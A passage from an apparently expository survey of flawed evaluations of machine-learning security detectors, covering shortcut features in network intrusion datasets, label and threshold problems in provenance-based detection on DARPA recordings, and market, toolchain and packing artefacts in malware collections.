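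CADE is the most instructive of Flood's re-runs because removing the feature and correcting the data had different effects. It is meant to warn when a deployed detector meets data unlike its training data. It learns to place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart, so an item far from every known class counts as new. The developers tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, using benign traffic from one day and three attacks: password guessing against SSH (a remote-login service), DoS Hulk and an infiltration. They trained it on the benign traffic and two of the attacks, and kept the third unseen.

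CADE's inputs included each flow's start time. All the attacks in the dataset took place within short periods, so the start time alone is nearly enough to identify them. Flood and Engelen re-ran the experiment with and without the timestamp, on both the original data and the version corrected by Liu's group. The table gives the F1 score for each attack when it was the one not seen in training.

| Unseen attack | With timestamp, original data | With timestamp, corrected data | Without timestamp, original data | Without timestamp, corrected data |
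|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.497 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.054 | 0.996 |

Flood's claim that performance was severely degraded in every set-up except the original holds in his table only for SSH password guessing. On the corrected data, CADE recognised the other two attacks as new without the timestamp. In the original data, whole stages of the infiltration attack are labelled benign. With those faulty labels, CADE scored 0.054 without the timestamp and 1.000 with it, which suggests that it had learned little besides when the infiltration took place.

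With SSH password guessing, the opposite happened. CADE, which had no labelled examples of the attack, missed it entirely once the timestamp was removed and the labels were corrected. Bad data can't easily explain this, because a random forest given labelled examples and a single feature can pick out the attack in the original recording with an F1 score of 1.0. An attack can therefore be trivial to classify from labelled examples and still not look new to a system like CADE.

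Flood also re-ran a test of AJSMA, a published method for disguising attack flows from a detector. AJSMA uses the detector's internal workings to choose which features to alter, while keeping the altered record consistent with network protocols. Its original test used UNSW-NB15, where the protocol and the time-to-live value are enough to identify almost every hostile flow. Flood therefore wrote a disguise that needs no knowledge of the detector. It relabels every attack flow as UDP (a simpler alternative to TCP), adjusts the round-trip time to match, and copies the time-to-live values of benign traffic.

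| Detector under attack | Success of AJSMA | Success of Flood's fixed change |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network AJSMA had analysed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other neural networks | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 1.000 |

Flood could not copy the original evaluation exactly, because AJSMA uses the detector's internal workings and his method does not. The perfect scores still indicate that all these detectors depended on a few testbed settings. AJSMA may be the better method against a detector that relies on something else, but no comparison on UNSW-NB15 could show that.

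The last re-run removed duplicated attacks as well as suspect features. Singla and colleagues had proposed using adversarial domain adaptation to train a detector for a rare attack from only 100 examples, by drawing on attacks with plentiful data. One network converts every flow into a form that a second network cannot classify as coming from the common or the rare group. Whatever separates hostile from benign flows in that form should then apply to both groups. They tested the method on UNSW-NB15, with one attack class held back as the rare one.

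The weakness is that the classes overlap. The three most common combinations of packet counts in the Exploits class also account for 40% of the Shellcode and Reconnaissance classes, and many of those flows appear to be the same event under different labels. A detector trained on the other classes had in effect already been trained on the "rare" one. Flood reproduced the published gain, then removed the flows that appeared in several classes and the features that separated the classes without good reason. The table shows the accuracy with Exploits as the rare class, the only case for which enough data remained.

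| Training method | Original data | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 60 passes through the data | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Ordinary network, 1,000 passes | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Domain adaptation | 0.880 | 0.835 |

Domain adaptation's advantage over a briefly trained ordinary network shrank from 6 percentage points on the original data to 1.5 on the cleaned data. When the ordinary network was trained for longer, it halved that advantage on the original data and beat domain adaptation on the cleaned data by almost a point.

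Flood, Engelen and colleagues first published these four re-runs in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024). The original papers were highly cited, had appeared at leading venues or had served as references for later work, and Flood examined no others in the same detail. All four had problems, which he regards as suggestive but too small a sample to be rigorous. He also stresses that poor data do not by themselves invalidate a method. For example, two of CADE's three scores held up on corrected data.

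### A 2026 audit of connected devices

These faults may not be limited to older datasets. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested this on CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a 2026 dataset of traffic from the Internet of Things (sensors, appliances and other networked devices). It holds 3.6 million flows, about a fifth of them hostile, most of them from 126 separate captures. Excluding one class, in which the attacker intercepts other devices' traffic, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows. Each type of attack also occurred in its own date range.

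Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on four sets of features. They split the data by whole capture, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated the split three times. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for benign and hostile flows.

| Features | Boosted decision trees | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75, including addresses but not timestamps | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.899 |
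| Addresses removed | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.893 |
| Traffic behaviour only (55 features) | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.906 |
| Behaviour plus timestamps | 0.993 | 0.974 | 0.841 | 0.906 |

Removing the addresses changed almost nothing, even though a single machine carried out the attacks. Scores rose by about four points when Roy and Minu also removed the port numbers and the details of applications and protocols, and they take this as evidence that these fields had tied the models to the testbed. The evidence is weak, because results varied by six to eight points between the three splits. The timestamp's effect on decision trees is much clearer. A tree can apply different rules to different periods, so it can isolate the days of an attack. A linear model can only treat later dates as more or less likely to contain attacks, which doesn't help when attacks and quiet periods alternate, and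 its score did not change.

Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Using behaviour alone, the boosted trees caught more than 99.9% of the denial-of-service, scanning and database attacks, which send many packets or open many connections, but 36% of the flows in the interception attack. Adding the timestamp raised that 36% to 99.5%.

None of the four models caught any of the DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through what look like ordinary name lookups. With all 75 features, three of the models had caught 28% of it, which Roy and Minu attributed to the attacker's address. Their published figures do not isolate the effect of the address, because the ports and application details were removed at the same time. The complete failure makes sense because there were 1,611 beacon flows among more than a million benign ones, and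 each looks like a normal lookup. Beacons are recognisable by their regular timing over many flows, which a detector that judges one flow at a time cannot detect.

The audit also compared this split by capture with the usual random split of flows. With the random split, the boosted trees caught up to 14 percentage points more of the attack flows (93.65% rather than 79.65%). Roy and Minu plausibly attribute the rise to flows from the same capture appearing in both the training and test sets, but the two methods also produce test sets with different mixtures of attacks, which alone would change the share caught. On the behaviour features, however, the random split lowered precision on attacks from 86.78% to 73.44% and the average F1 score by four points.

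### Reading the rules out of a detector

All these tests need someone to guess which feature is suspect. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool that helps to find it. Given a trained detector and its training data, Trustee trains a decision tree to reproduce the detector's decisions. A person can read the tree as a series of yes-or-no questions. Trustee builds several candidate trees, keeps the one that agrees best with the others, and can prune it to the few branches that handle most of the data. An F1 score measures how closely the tree's decisions match the detector's.

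The plainest case is a neural network that separates VPN traffic (connections through an encrypted tunnel) from other traffic, with a published precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all its decisions with a decision tree that used three bytes. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes. The most useful byte was a protocol number in one class and part of a network card's address in the other.

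Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote those three bytes, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955 because the network had other shortcuts. The score dropped to 0.398, which they compare to tossing a coin, only when they scrambled the first 128 of the 784 bytes. A detector that still scores well without one suspect feature may therefore be using another of the same sort.

Jacobs and colleagues next examined a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 to recognise attacks including Heartbleed. In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a message that overstates its length, and a vulnerable server fills the gap with data from its memory. The dataset has so few Heartbleed flows that only three were in the test portion, and the researchers copied those in the training portion to balance the classes. The tree identified Heartbleed from one feature, the size of the server's largest reply packet. A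 second feature, the total time between reply packets, worked almost as well, because the attack in the recording never closed its connections.

They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same tool and similar packet sizes, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest detected none of them.

That result also casts doubt on the tree, whose single test of packet size should still have picked out the new flows. The forest must therefore have relied on more than the tree captured. Trustee's trees copied the detector faithfully on data like the training data, but they may not do so on unfamiliar traffic. Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues accept in a later editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, that a decision tree cannot adequately imitate every complex model.

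Willinger and colleagues, most of whom had worked on Trustee, searched more widely for published network models with F1 scores near 1 whose code and data still reproduced the result. They found eight papers describing nine models, judged none of the nine credible, and traced every failure to the training data. The search was informal, and the nine include models for tasks such as adjusting video quality, so the result is weak evidence of how often intrusion detectors fail. Finding a single shortcut is enough to show that a detector cannot be trusted as it stands, but, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, a detector in which none is found may still be unsound.

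### Another network

Jacobs and colleagues tested nPrintML on CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset that others had recorded. nPrintML represents the first five packets of a flow as 4,480 features, one for each bit that their headers could contain. It scored an F1 of 0.999. Using Trustee, they found that its main rules relied on bits of the time-to-live field, which had also distinguished attacks in the DARPA recordings. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attackers were outside the network and the ordinary users inside, and the attacking machines ran different operating systems. Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live bits and retrained, then repeated this with the most useful remaining bits. When only one optional TCP field was left, the F1 was still 0.990.

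They then recorded 12 hours of traffic on the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and labelled it with Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program. From this traffic they took about 1,350 flows each of denial-of-service attempts, port scans and traffic that had raised no alert.

nPrintML classed most of this traffic as benign. It detected none of the denial-of-service attempts and about one in seven of the port scans, and only 12% of the flows that it marked as scans really were scans. Even for benign traffic its F1 score was only 0.722, and the average over the three classes was 0.282.

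Shortcuts may not explain the whole fall from 0.999 to 0.282, because the campus attacks also differed from those in the training data and the labels are only as accurate as Suricata's alerts. Jacobs and colleagues did, however, trace the failure on port scans to a shortcut. Most scans in the nPrintML training data consisted of one packet, and the detector recognised them by the absence of a second. On the campus network, most scans included a second packet, which cancels the connection.

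Other researchers also report that detectors transfer poorly. D'hooge and colleagues note that published methods fail on a second dataset even when it was collected under very similar conditions, and Catillo and colleagues cite several studies in which detectors did not transfer between similar attacks. Yan and colleagues trained ten models on one day of CIC-IDS-2017, which included web attacks and an infiltration, and tested them on web attacks from a day of CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. Many failed outright. The training day, a Thursday, has few web attacks, and its labels differ more between versions of CIC-IDS-2017 than those of any other day, so scarce examples and poor labels may have contributed to the failures.

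Researchers disagree about the remedy. Yan and colleagues alter the training data by splitting each sequence of packet lengths into slow trends and rapid fluctuations, then combining the trends of one flow with the fluctuations of another, so that a model cannot rely on an exact sequence. This improved most of their results but slightly increased false alarms. In the test across the two Canadian datasets, it raised one model from complete failure to an F1 score of 0.496. Flood instead wrote rules about how traffic should behave and trained neural networks to follow them, which he reports improved accuracy across datasets by more than 35%. Detectors can evidently learn patterns that carry over to other datasets when their training encourages it.

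Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, distrust altered data because borrowed techniques such as adding noise ignore the constraints that protocols place on real traffic. They prefer to collect more data, and built a platform, netUnicorn, to make that easier. In their method, a researcher trains a detector, extracts a decision tree from it, looks for a rule that makes no sense, and works out what in the collection produced it. The researcher then records new traffic without that pattern and trains again. Beltiukov and colleagues do not claim that the resulting detector will work everywhere. Each round removes only the shortcuts that somebody has noticed, and the VPN classifier and nPrintML both had other shortcuts available.

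## Do records from inside the computer give a sounder test?

A flow record shows that two machines exchanged data, but not which program was responsible or what it did next. An operating system can log both. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) called such logs the ideal data for finding intrusions, because they cover the whole system whichever route an attacker takes. But the tests that use these logs share many faults with the network datasets. On the most popular log datasets, a list of known program names matches or beats neural networks on several important measures.

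### From a log to an anomaly score

*Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web server answering a request. The log shows that the server program received data from an address, opened the file index.html, read it, sent data back and closed the file. A provenance graph represents the program, the file and the address as nodes, and each action as an edge with a type and a time. Nodes also carry text, such as a file's path or the command that started a process (a running program).

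Most recent detectors train only on harmless activity. They turn the text in the records into numbers and train a neural network on a task such as guessing which type of action links two nodes. Many use a graph neural network, which also takes in information from each node's neighbours. The network guesses worse on activity unlike its training data, so the size of its error serves as an anomaly score. Because training includes no attacks, the network cannot learn the quirks of staged attacks the way nPrintML did. It can still benefit from those quirks if they make the attacks differ from the background for reasons unrelated to their being attacks.

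### The DARPA recordings

Researchers mostly test these detectors on data from Transparent Computing, a DARPA programme that ran a series of staged attacks called engagements. The first took place in October 2016. Eshete, Gjomemo and colleagues (2016) analysed its data in *Attack Analysis Results for Adversarial Engagement 1* without knowing what the attackers had done, though later researchers have had that information. The third engagement lasted two weeks in April 2018. *Xanthus* (2020) describes red teams (people employed to play the attacker) attacking machines that ran five different recording systems. The recordings are named after these systems: Cadets, ClearScope, FiveDirections, Theia and Trace. In the Theia recording, attackers used phishing emails and flaws in the Firefox browser against a Linux machine. Another engagement followed in 2019, and a related collection called OpTC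 covers Windows machines.

Early results looked excellent, with *UNICORN* (2020) reporting scores between 0.98 and 1.0 on three of the 2018 recordings. But DARPA had described the attacks only in outline, so researchers had to decide which nodes to label malicious. Some labelled everything within two links of a known malicious node, and others labelled everything that descended from one. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes a manual check of the recordings against the documentation, which found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per recording, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

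The list of malicious nodes used for scoring can decide a detector's result. On Cadets, the list supplied with the detector ThreaTrace has 12,852 malicious nodes and the one made for Orthrus has 46. Moon and colleagues scored the same alarms from another detector, Magic, against both lists, but do not say which list is right. Magic's precision was 0.944 with ThreaTrace's list and below 0.001 with the Orthrus list.

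Published results are also hard to check. In *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning*, Abrar, Shamail and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce eight detectors from leading venues. They ran into incomplete or broken code, missing datasets and unclear descriptions of the experiments.

### Simple detectors and conspicuous attacks

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, avoided part of this problem by rebuilding eight detectors in one framework. They found that a small neural network, Velox, matched or beat the best of them on five of seven DARPA datasets. Velox takes one action at a time and predicts its type from the text of the two nodes involved, without a graph neural network.

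They compared the detectors by attack detection precision (ADP). To compute it, one goes down the list of nodes from most to least suspicious and records, at each level of precision, the share of attacks with at least one node reached so far. A score of 1 means that every attack shows up before any false alarm.

Moon and colleagues found that the framework used ADP on the test set to choose among the versions saved during training. They trained each detector 40 times and compared that choice with keeping the final version.

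| Recording | Detector | ADP, version chosen on test data | ADP, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| Cadets | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Theia | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Theia | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 |

The scores fell by between 44% and 52%, but on each recording the two detectors ranked in the same order as before. The case for simple detectors therefore holds up better than the scores.

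A fault in the code also weakens the explanation for Velox's success. It gave Velox more information than the text, which Bilot and Pasquier had been surprised to find was enough by itself. When a node was the source of some actions in a batch and the target of d others, the code multiplied the node's numbers by 1 + 1/d, which gave the network information about how busy the node was. Correcting this lowered Velox's ADP on Cadets and had no clear effect on Theia. With a different encoding of file paths, the corrected Velox scored 1.00 on Cadets, so a simple detector can still do very well there.

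One reason may be that the recordings are easy to classify. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, looked for background activity that recurs at predictable intervals, as scripted activity does, and measured how much of the attack activity also occurred in harmless training data. They tested four detectors on the DARPA recordings and two other collections. Synthetic background activity made it much easier for all four to recognise harmless activity, and conspicuous attacks made malicious activity easier to catch.

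### A stricter protocol

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared detectors only on datasets that met three conditions. Each dataset needed reproducible labels for malicious processes, a public audit of its artefacts, and enough separate attacks to keep the last days for testing and still have an attack in the validation data.

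Four of the five 2018 recordings qualified. The fifth, ClearScope, has no compatible labels, and its timestamps are in arbitrary units. Guerra and colleagues found no public audit of the 2019 recordings. Each OpTC machine was attacked only once, and the OpTC labels are of a different kind. The researchers used ATLASv2, a Windows collection whose attacks all fall within one two-day period, only as supporting evidence.

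For each recording, Guerra and colleagues reserved the last two to four days for the final test. They used earlier days to choose a version of each detector and set the threshold at the highest score of any benign validation process. Moon and colleagues criticise this rule because it depends on the amount of validation data, but it keeps test data out of the choice of threshold. Guerra and colleagues also disabled a step in Orthrus that sorts the test scores into clusters, because it uses scores that nobody would have in advance. They trained each detector five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

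They compared three published detectors with an allowlist and with Theseus, a larger model of their own. The allowlist simply flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in training. The table shows each method's F1 score for identifying the attack's processes.

| Recording | Allowlist | Orthrus | Velox | Magic | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
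| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the best F1 score on all four recordings, although two of its wins mean little. On FiveDirections it flagged 322 processes, of which one was malicious. On Cadets about 15 of its 36 alarms were correct, but it found only 1% of the attack processes, and Velox's few alarms there were more precise. It did better on the other two recordings. The published rates imply that it found about 40 of 49 attack processes on Trace, with 700 alarms, and 40 of 67 on Theia, with 226. Flagging unfamiliar command lines instead of program names raised the number of alarms on Trace to 690,666.

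The threshold rule accounts for some of the zeros. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Theseus's threshold on Theia to 60% of its original value, its F1 score rose from 0.251 to 0.623, with about an eighth of the allowlist's false-positive rate. Velox on Trace reached 0.162 at 30% of its original threshold, which also beats the allowlist, but with a much higher false-positive rate. A security team could not have known to choose these thresholds, because Guerra and colleagues found them by comparing test results across a range of values. The learned detectors had still picked up something useful that the fixed threshold hid, so the allowlist's better scores are not evidence that learning is pointless. But those scores do show that a detector can get a good F1 score on these recordings without having learned how attacks behave. The allowlist would miss an attacker who used only programs already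 on the machine.

### Why Theia is different

Theia is the only one of the four recordings on which Theseus clearly outranked the other learned detectors. Guerra and colleagues looked for an explanation in the text attached to the nodes. They measured completeness, the share of text fields that contain anything, and entropy, which reflects how varied the words in those fields are. A field's entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over its distinct words, where p is each word's share of all the words in the field. An entropy of h bits is equivalent to 2^h equally common words, so Theia's 7.72 bits correspond to about 210. Guerra and colleagues multiplied completeness by average entropy to get a single figure for "semantic signal quality".

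The last two columns of the table give average precision, which rewards a detector for ranking all the attack's processes above the benign ones.

| Recording | Completeness | Entropy (bits) | Signal quality | Theseus | Best other learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 24.0% | 7.25 | 1.74 | 0.215 | 0.266 |
| FiveDirections | 42.4% | 9.35 | 3.97 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Trace | 53.0% | 5.56 | 2.95 | 0.026 | 0.062 |
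| Theia | 87.0% | 7.72 | 6.72 | 0.551 | 0.088 |

The other recordings, for different reasons, contain little useful text for a model that looks for meaning in program names and commands. Cadets has only 130 different command lines for nearly 225,000 processes, and a few simple commands such as "sleep" dominate. FiveDirections has the most varied text, but only 3.1% of its processes have a command line. Trace has tens of millions of records, but their contents are repetitive.

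This explanation is plausible, but four recordings are not enough to establish it. FiveDirections has the second-highest signal quality but the worst results, so signal quality separates Theia from the other three recordings without predicting their results. The recordings also differ in their attacks and background activity. ATLASv2 fits the explanation only loosely. Theseus had higher average precision than Velox on the machine with richer text, and Velox did better on the other, but the allowlist again had the best F1 score on both.

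The size of Theseus's lead on Theia also depends on its settings. Guerra and colleagues tested it with and without counts of each node's connections, and their main results use whichever version had the higher average precision on each recording. For Theia, that version leaves the counts out. Including them lowers average precision from 0.551 to 0.312, still well ahead of the other detectors. If test results guided that choice, the lead is somewhat overstated. However, they did not always keep the best version, since dropping process-creation events would have raised average precision to 0.650.

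### One alarm or the whole attack

A security team needs an alarm to learn that an attack is under way, and then has to find the processes involved to remove the attacker. Guerra and colleagues measured how well detectors raise the alarm and how well they identify those processes, and a detector can be good at one and poor at the other.

| Recording | Detector | Precision of alarms | ADP | Average precision | F1 score |
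|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | Velox | 0.883 | 0.870 | 0.266 | 0.007 |
| Cadets | Theseus | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.000 |
| Theia | Velox | 0.141 | 0.512 | 0.028 | 0.097 |
| Theia | Theseus | 0.605 | 0.469 | 0.551 | 0.251 |

On Cadets, most of Velox's alarms were genuine, but it found less than 1% of the attack's processes. On Theia, Velox beat Theseus on ADP but scored far lower on average precision. ADP gives full credit for an attack once one of its nodes ranks high enough. Average precision counts every process, so a detector that reliably raises one good alarm per attack can still score badly on it. Averaging the two scores would hide whether a detector is good at detecting attacks or at finding all the processes involved.

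Bilot and Pasquier argue that a practical detector should find every attack with few false alarms, but need not find every node. Orthrus therefore has a separate step that traces the rest of the attack from its first alarms. This division of labour is reasonable, but even for judging the alarm step, ADP does not show how many nodes a team must inspect. Moon and colleagues found one trained copy of Orthrus with an ADP of 0.501 in which the last attack to appear in the ranking did so at position 6,754.

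### Limits of the re-evaluation

Guerra and colleagues tested on days later than all their other data but, because attacks were scarce, drew their training and validation days from a single earlier pool. For Theia they trained on 11 April, validated on 10 April and tested on 12 and 13 April. For Trace, the validation day falls between the two training days. This leaks nothing from the test period, but validating on a day before some of the training data doesn't measure how scores drift after training, which matters for a threshold that has to work on later days. The researchers also used validation attacks to select a version of each detector, but a team deploying one may have no recorded attacks on its own machines.

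The labels bring other compromises. A process counts as malicious if it lies on a chain connecting the attack's origin to its final effects. Guerra and colleagues excluded processes that the attacker may have influenced but that lie off this chain. This avoids guesswork but removes difficult cases that a deployed detector would have to judge. Failed break-in attempts can also fall outside the chain. Much of the raw log never reaches the detectors. In Trace, the standard graph drops the 59% of events that involve something other than a process, file or network connection.

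Even the two audits give the same detector very different scores. Guerra and colleagues measured Velox's ADP on Cadets at 0.870, while Moon and colleagues, who used the short Orthrus list of malicious nodes, measured 0.179. The recall figures from Guerra and colleagues imply about 1,400 attack processes on Cadets, against 46 nodes on the Orthrus list. A longer list makes it easier to flag at least one item from each attack, which may explain much of the difference.

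Neither audit tested attackers who disguise their activity as that of normal programs. Guerra and colleagues argue that such a test should wait for better recordings, because a disguise that succeeds on the current ones might reveal a weakness of the dataset and little about the detector.

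## How do malware collections give away the answer?

When researchers combine files from several sources and years, a malware detector can score well by recognising where a file came from or how old it is. Malware collections should otherwise avoid the faults of testbed recordings, because researchers rarely have to stage attacks and can download millions of suspicious files that people have uploaded to public services. Most of the evidence concerns Android apps, for which researchers have a very large public archive, but collections of Windows, Linux and macOS programs have similar flaws.

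### Where the apps, labels and dates come from

The Android archive, AndroZoo, crawls app shops, mainly Google Play and Chinese markets such as Anzhi and AppChina. It also takes in apps from malware repositories such as VirusShare. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 25.4 million apps. Each app's record includes a date, the markets that carried it, and the number of antivirus products on VirusTotal that flagged it.

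Researchers label an app by how many antivirus products flag it, and they choose the cut-offs themselves. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) treated an app as benign if no product flagged it and as malware if at least four did. It left out the "grayware" in between, about 13% of the archive. That share is small because most apps are benign, but *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a threshold of four discards more than 56% of apps with at least one flag.

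An app that no antivirus engine flags can still be malicious. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 malicious apps that security experts had described in published reports. Some samples of one family, Gigabud, had no flags, so the usual rule would label them benign. Verdicts can also change at first. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection at December 2016 because earlier work had found that antivirus verdicts become stable after roughly a year.

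A malware family is a group of samples that share code, and its name usually comes from antivirus companies too. These names are less reliable than the companies' verdicts on whether a sample is malicious. When researchers rescanned a well-known malware collection from 2010–2012, about 19% of the family names had changed. Bai and colleagues checked two tools that reduce the companies' competing names to a single one. On 25.38% of the samples that both tools could name, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the expert reports. Two family classifiers scored above 96% when trained on the experts' names, but only about 60% when trained on antivirus names and tested against the experts' names. Some of that gap may come from naming differences, since a tool can group samples correctly under the wrong name, and the experts themselves sometimes disagree. These errors affect claims about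 how many "new families" a test contains more than decisions about whether an app is malicious.

Dates are the least obvious problem, because one app can have several.

| Date | What it records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build date | The last change to the file that holds the app's code | Attackers can alter it, and Android build tools released after 2016 remove it by default |
| Upload date | When the app appeared on a market | Differs between markets |
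| Crawl date | When AndroZoo collected the app | Depends on when the crawler came by |
| First-submission date | When somebody first sent the app to VirusTotal | Depends on when somebody became suspicious or curious |

A researcher training on old apps and testing on new ones has to pick one of these, and the choice decides which apps count as old.

### Malware from one shop, benign apps from another

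The app markets in the AndroZoo archive differ greatly in how much malware they carry. Arp and colleagues found that a randomly chosen app comes from Google Play about 80% of the time, while 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples the archive without considering markets therefore gets benign apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from other markets.

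To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Anzhi and AppChina to one, and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They trained the same kind of simple linear model on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. DREBIN's features include the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains.

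| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

When all the apps came from Google Play, DREBIN missed 15.4% of the malware, up from 3.6%. Its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, because ten of every eleven apps were benign.

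One of the five features that DREBIN used most to recognise benign apps was the address play.google.com. An app that links to Google Play probably came from there, and in the first mixture that was enough to mark it as benign. Malware on Google Play might also be harder to catch because it had to get into the shop, which would lower recall without any shortcut.

Chow and colleagues ran a more decisive test with 60,000 apps, half from Google Play and half from other markets. In some of their datasets, all the benign apps came from one source and all the malware from the other. They then tested the detectors on data with the same arrangement and on data with the sources swapped. The table gives F1 scores for DREBIN and HCC, a neural network that also learns from malware family names and was usually the best of the five detectors they tried.

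| Training data | Test data | DREBIN | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play only | Google Play only | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Other markets only | Other markets only | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Google Play only | Other markets only | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other markets only | Google Play only | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Each class from its own source | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Each class from its own source | Sources swapped | 0.082 | 0.076 |

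The detectors scored highest under the most flawed experimental design. When the sources of malicious and benign apps were swapped, the detectors did worse than a program that flagged every app, so they were mostly sorting apps by app store. Malware that is harder to detect on Google Play cannot explain this reversal.

The middle rows of the table show a separate problem, which is that a detector trained on one market does badly on another even when both classes come from the same source. Apps therefore differ between markets for reasons unrelated to any flaw in the dataset. Training on an even mixture largely solved this, with DREBIN scoring 0.740 on Google Play and 0.659 elsewhere, close to its single-market results. Chow and colleagues recommend drawing both classes from the same markets and reporting the score for each market separately. Because they split these apps at random and ignored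 dates, even the scores in the sound rows are probably too high.

### Marks left by compilers and packers

Windows has no central shop for most of its software, and researchers typically take malware from one archive and benign programs from somewhere else. The equivalent of the market is often the compiler toolchain, the set of programs that turns source code into an executable file. Each toolchain arranges its output in its own way, whatever the code does.

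A November 2026 experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested this on 184,103 Windows files. The malware came from a public archive and the benign files from open-source toolchains. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, separated them almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999993. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.92% of the malware. The experiment also held back 3,634 benign files, including copies of Python, .NET and PowerShell, from Microsoft's own toolchain, which was absent from training.

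On these files the area under the curve fell to 0.958, which means that a random malicious file still outscored a random benign one about 96% of the time. But 18% of the unfamiliar benign files scored above 0.999, as high as any malicious file. A threshold high enough to let 99% of them through also missed every malicious file, so MalConv detected nothing at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it flagged 29.9% of the unfamiliar benign files, compared with 0.09% of those from known toolchains. If one in every 1,000 of a company's new files were malicious, a filter like this would send about 0.2% of new files for closer inspection while the company's software came from known toolchains, and about 30% after a change of toolchain.

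MalConv reads only the first two megabytes of a file, so it might have missed useful information after that point. A successor that reads whole files did little better, with a recall of 0.22 at a 1% false-positive rate. A model that uses structural features, such as those from the file's header, still performed well, with an area under the curve of 0.9996 and a recall of 0.992. However, the test replaced only the benign files, and the replacements came from a handful of products. Even a simple count of how often each byte value occurs reached 0.990 on the original collection, so the structural model could still depend on some other regularity that the held-back files happened to share with the rest of the benign software.

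The same work found equally trivial differences on other systems. On Linux, 61% of the benign programs but only 0.85% of the malware were compiled with a standard option that lets a program load at any memory address. On macOS, 65% of the malware in the training period but none of the benign programs came as "universal" files, which run on both of Apple's processor types. A model that looked only at headers used this difference to reach an area under the curve of 0.999 during validation. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware was universal, and the model's score dropped to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

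Packing is another such mark. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide their code, and ordinary companies use them to shrink files or protect their products. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) used 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed benign files, 4,396 unpacked benign files and no unpacked malware. A detector trained on the whole collection could learn that unpacked files are always safe.

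Mohammed and Zhang trained a neural network on six mixtures of 8,792 files. Half of each mixture was packed malware, and the benign half went in steps from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. They used Trustee, which had exposed shortcuts in network detectors, to list the most important features, and looked up each one in the files by hand. Between 85% and 90% of those features were traces of packing, details of the file format or stray fragments of text. This was still true when every file was packed and packing could no longer separate the classes, so balancing the data for one artefact had pushed the detector towards others. They decided for themselves which features reflected malicious behaviour, and a detector that never runs the file has little behaviour to examine, so the exact percentage matters less than its stability across the six mixtures.

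### Training on the future

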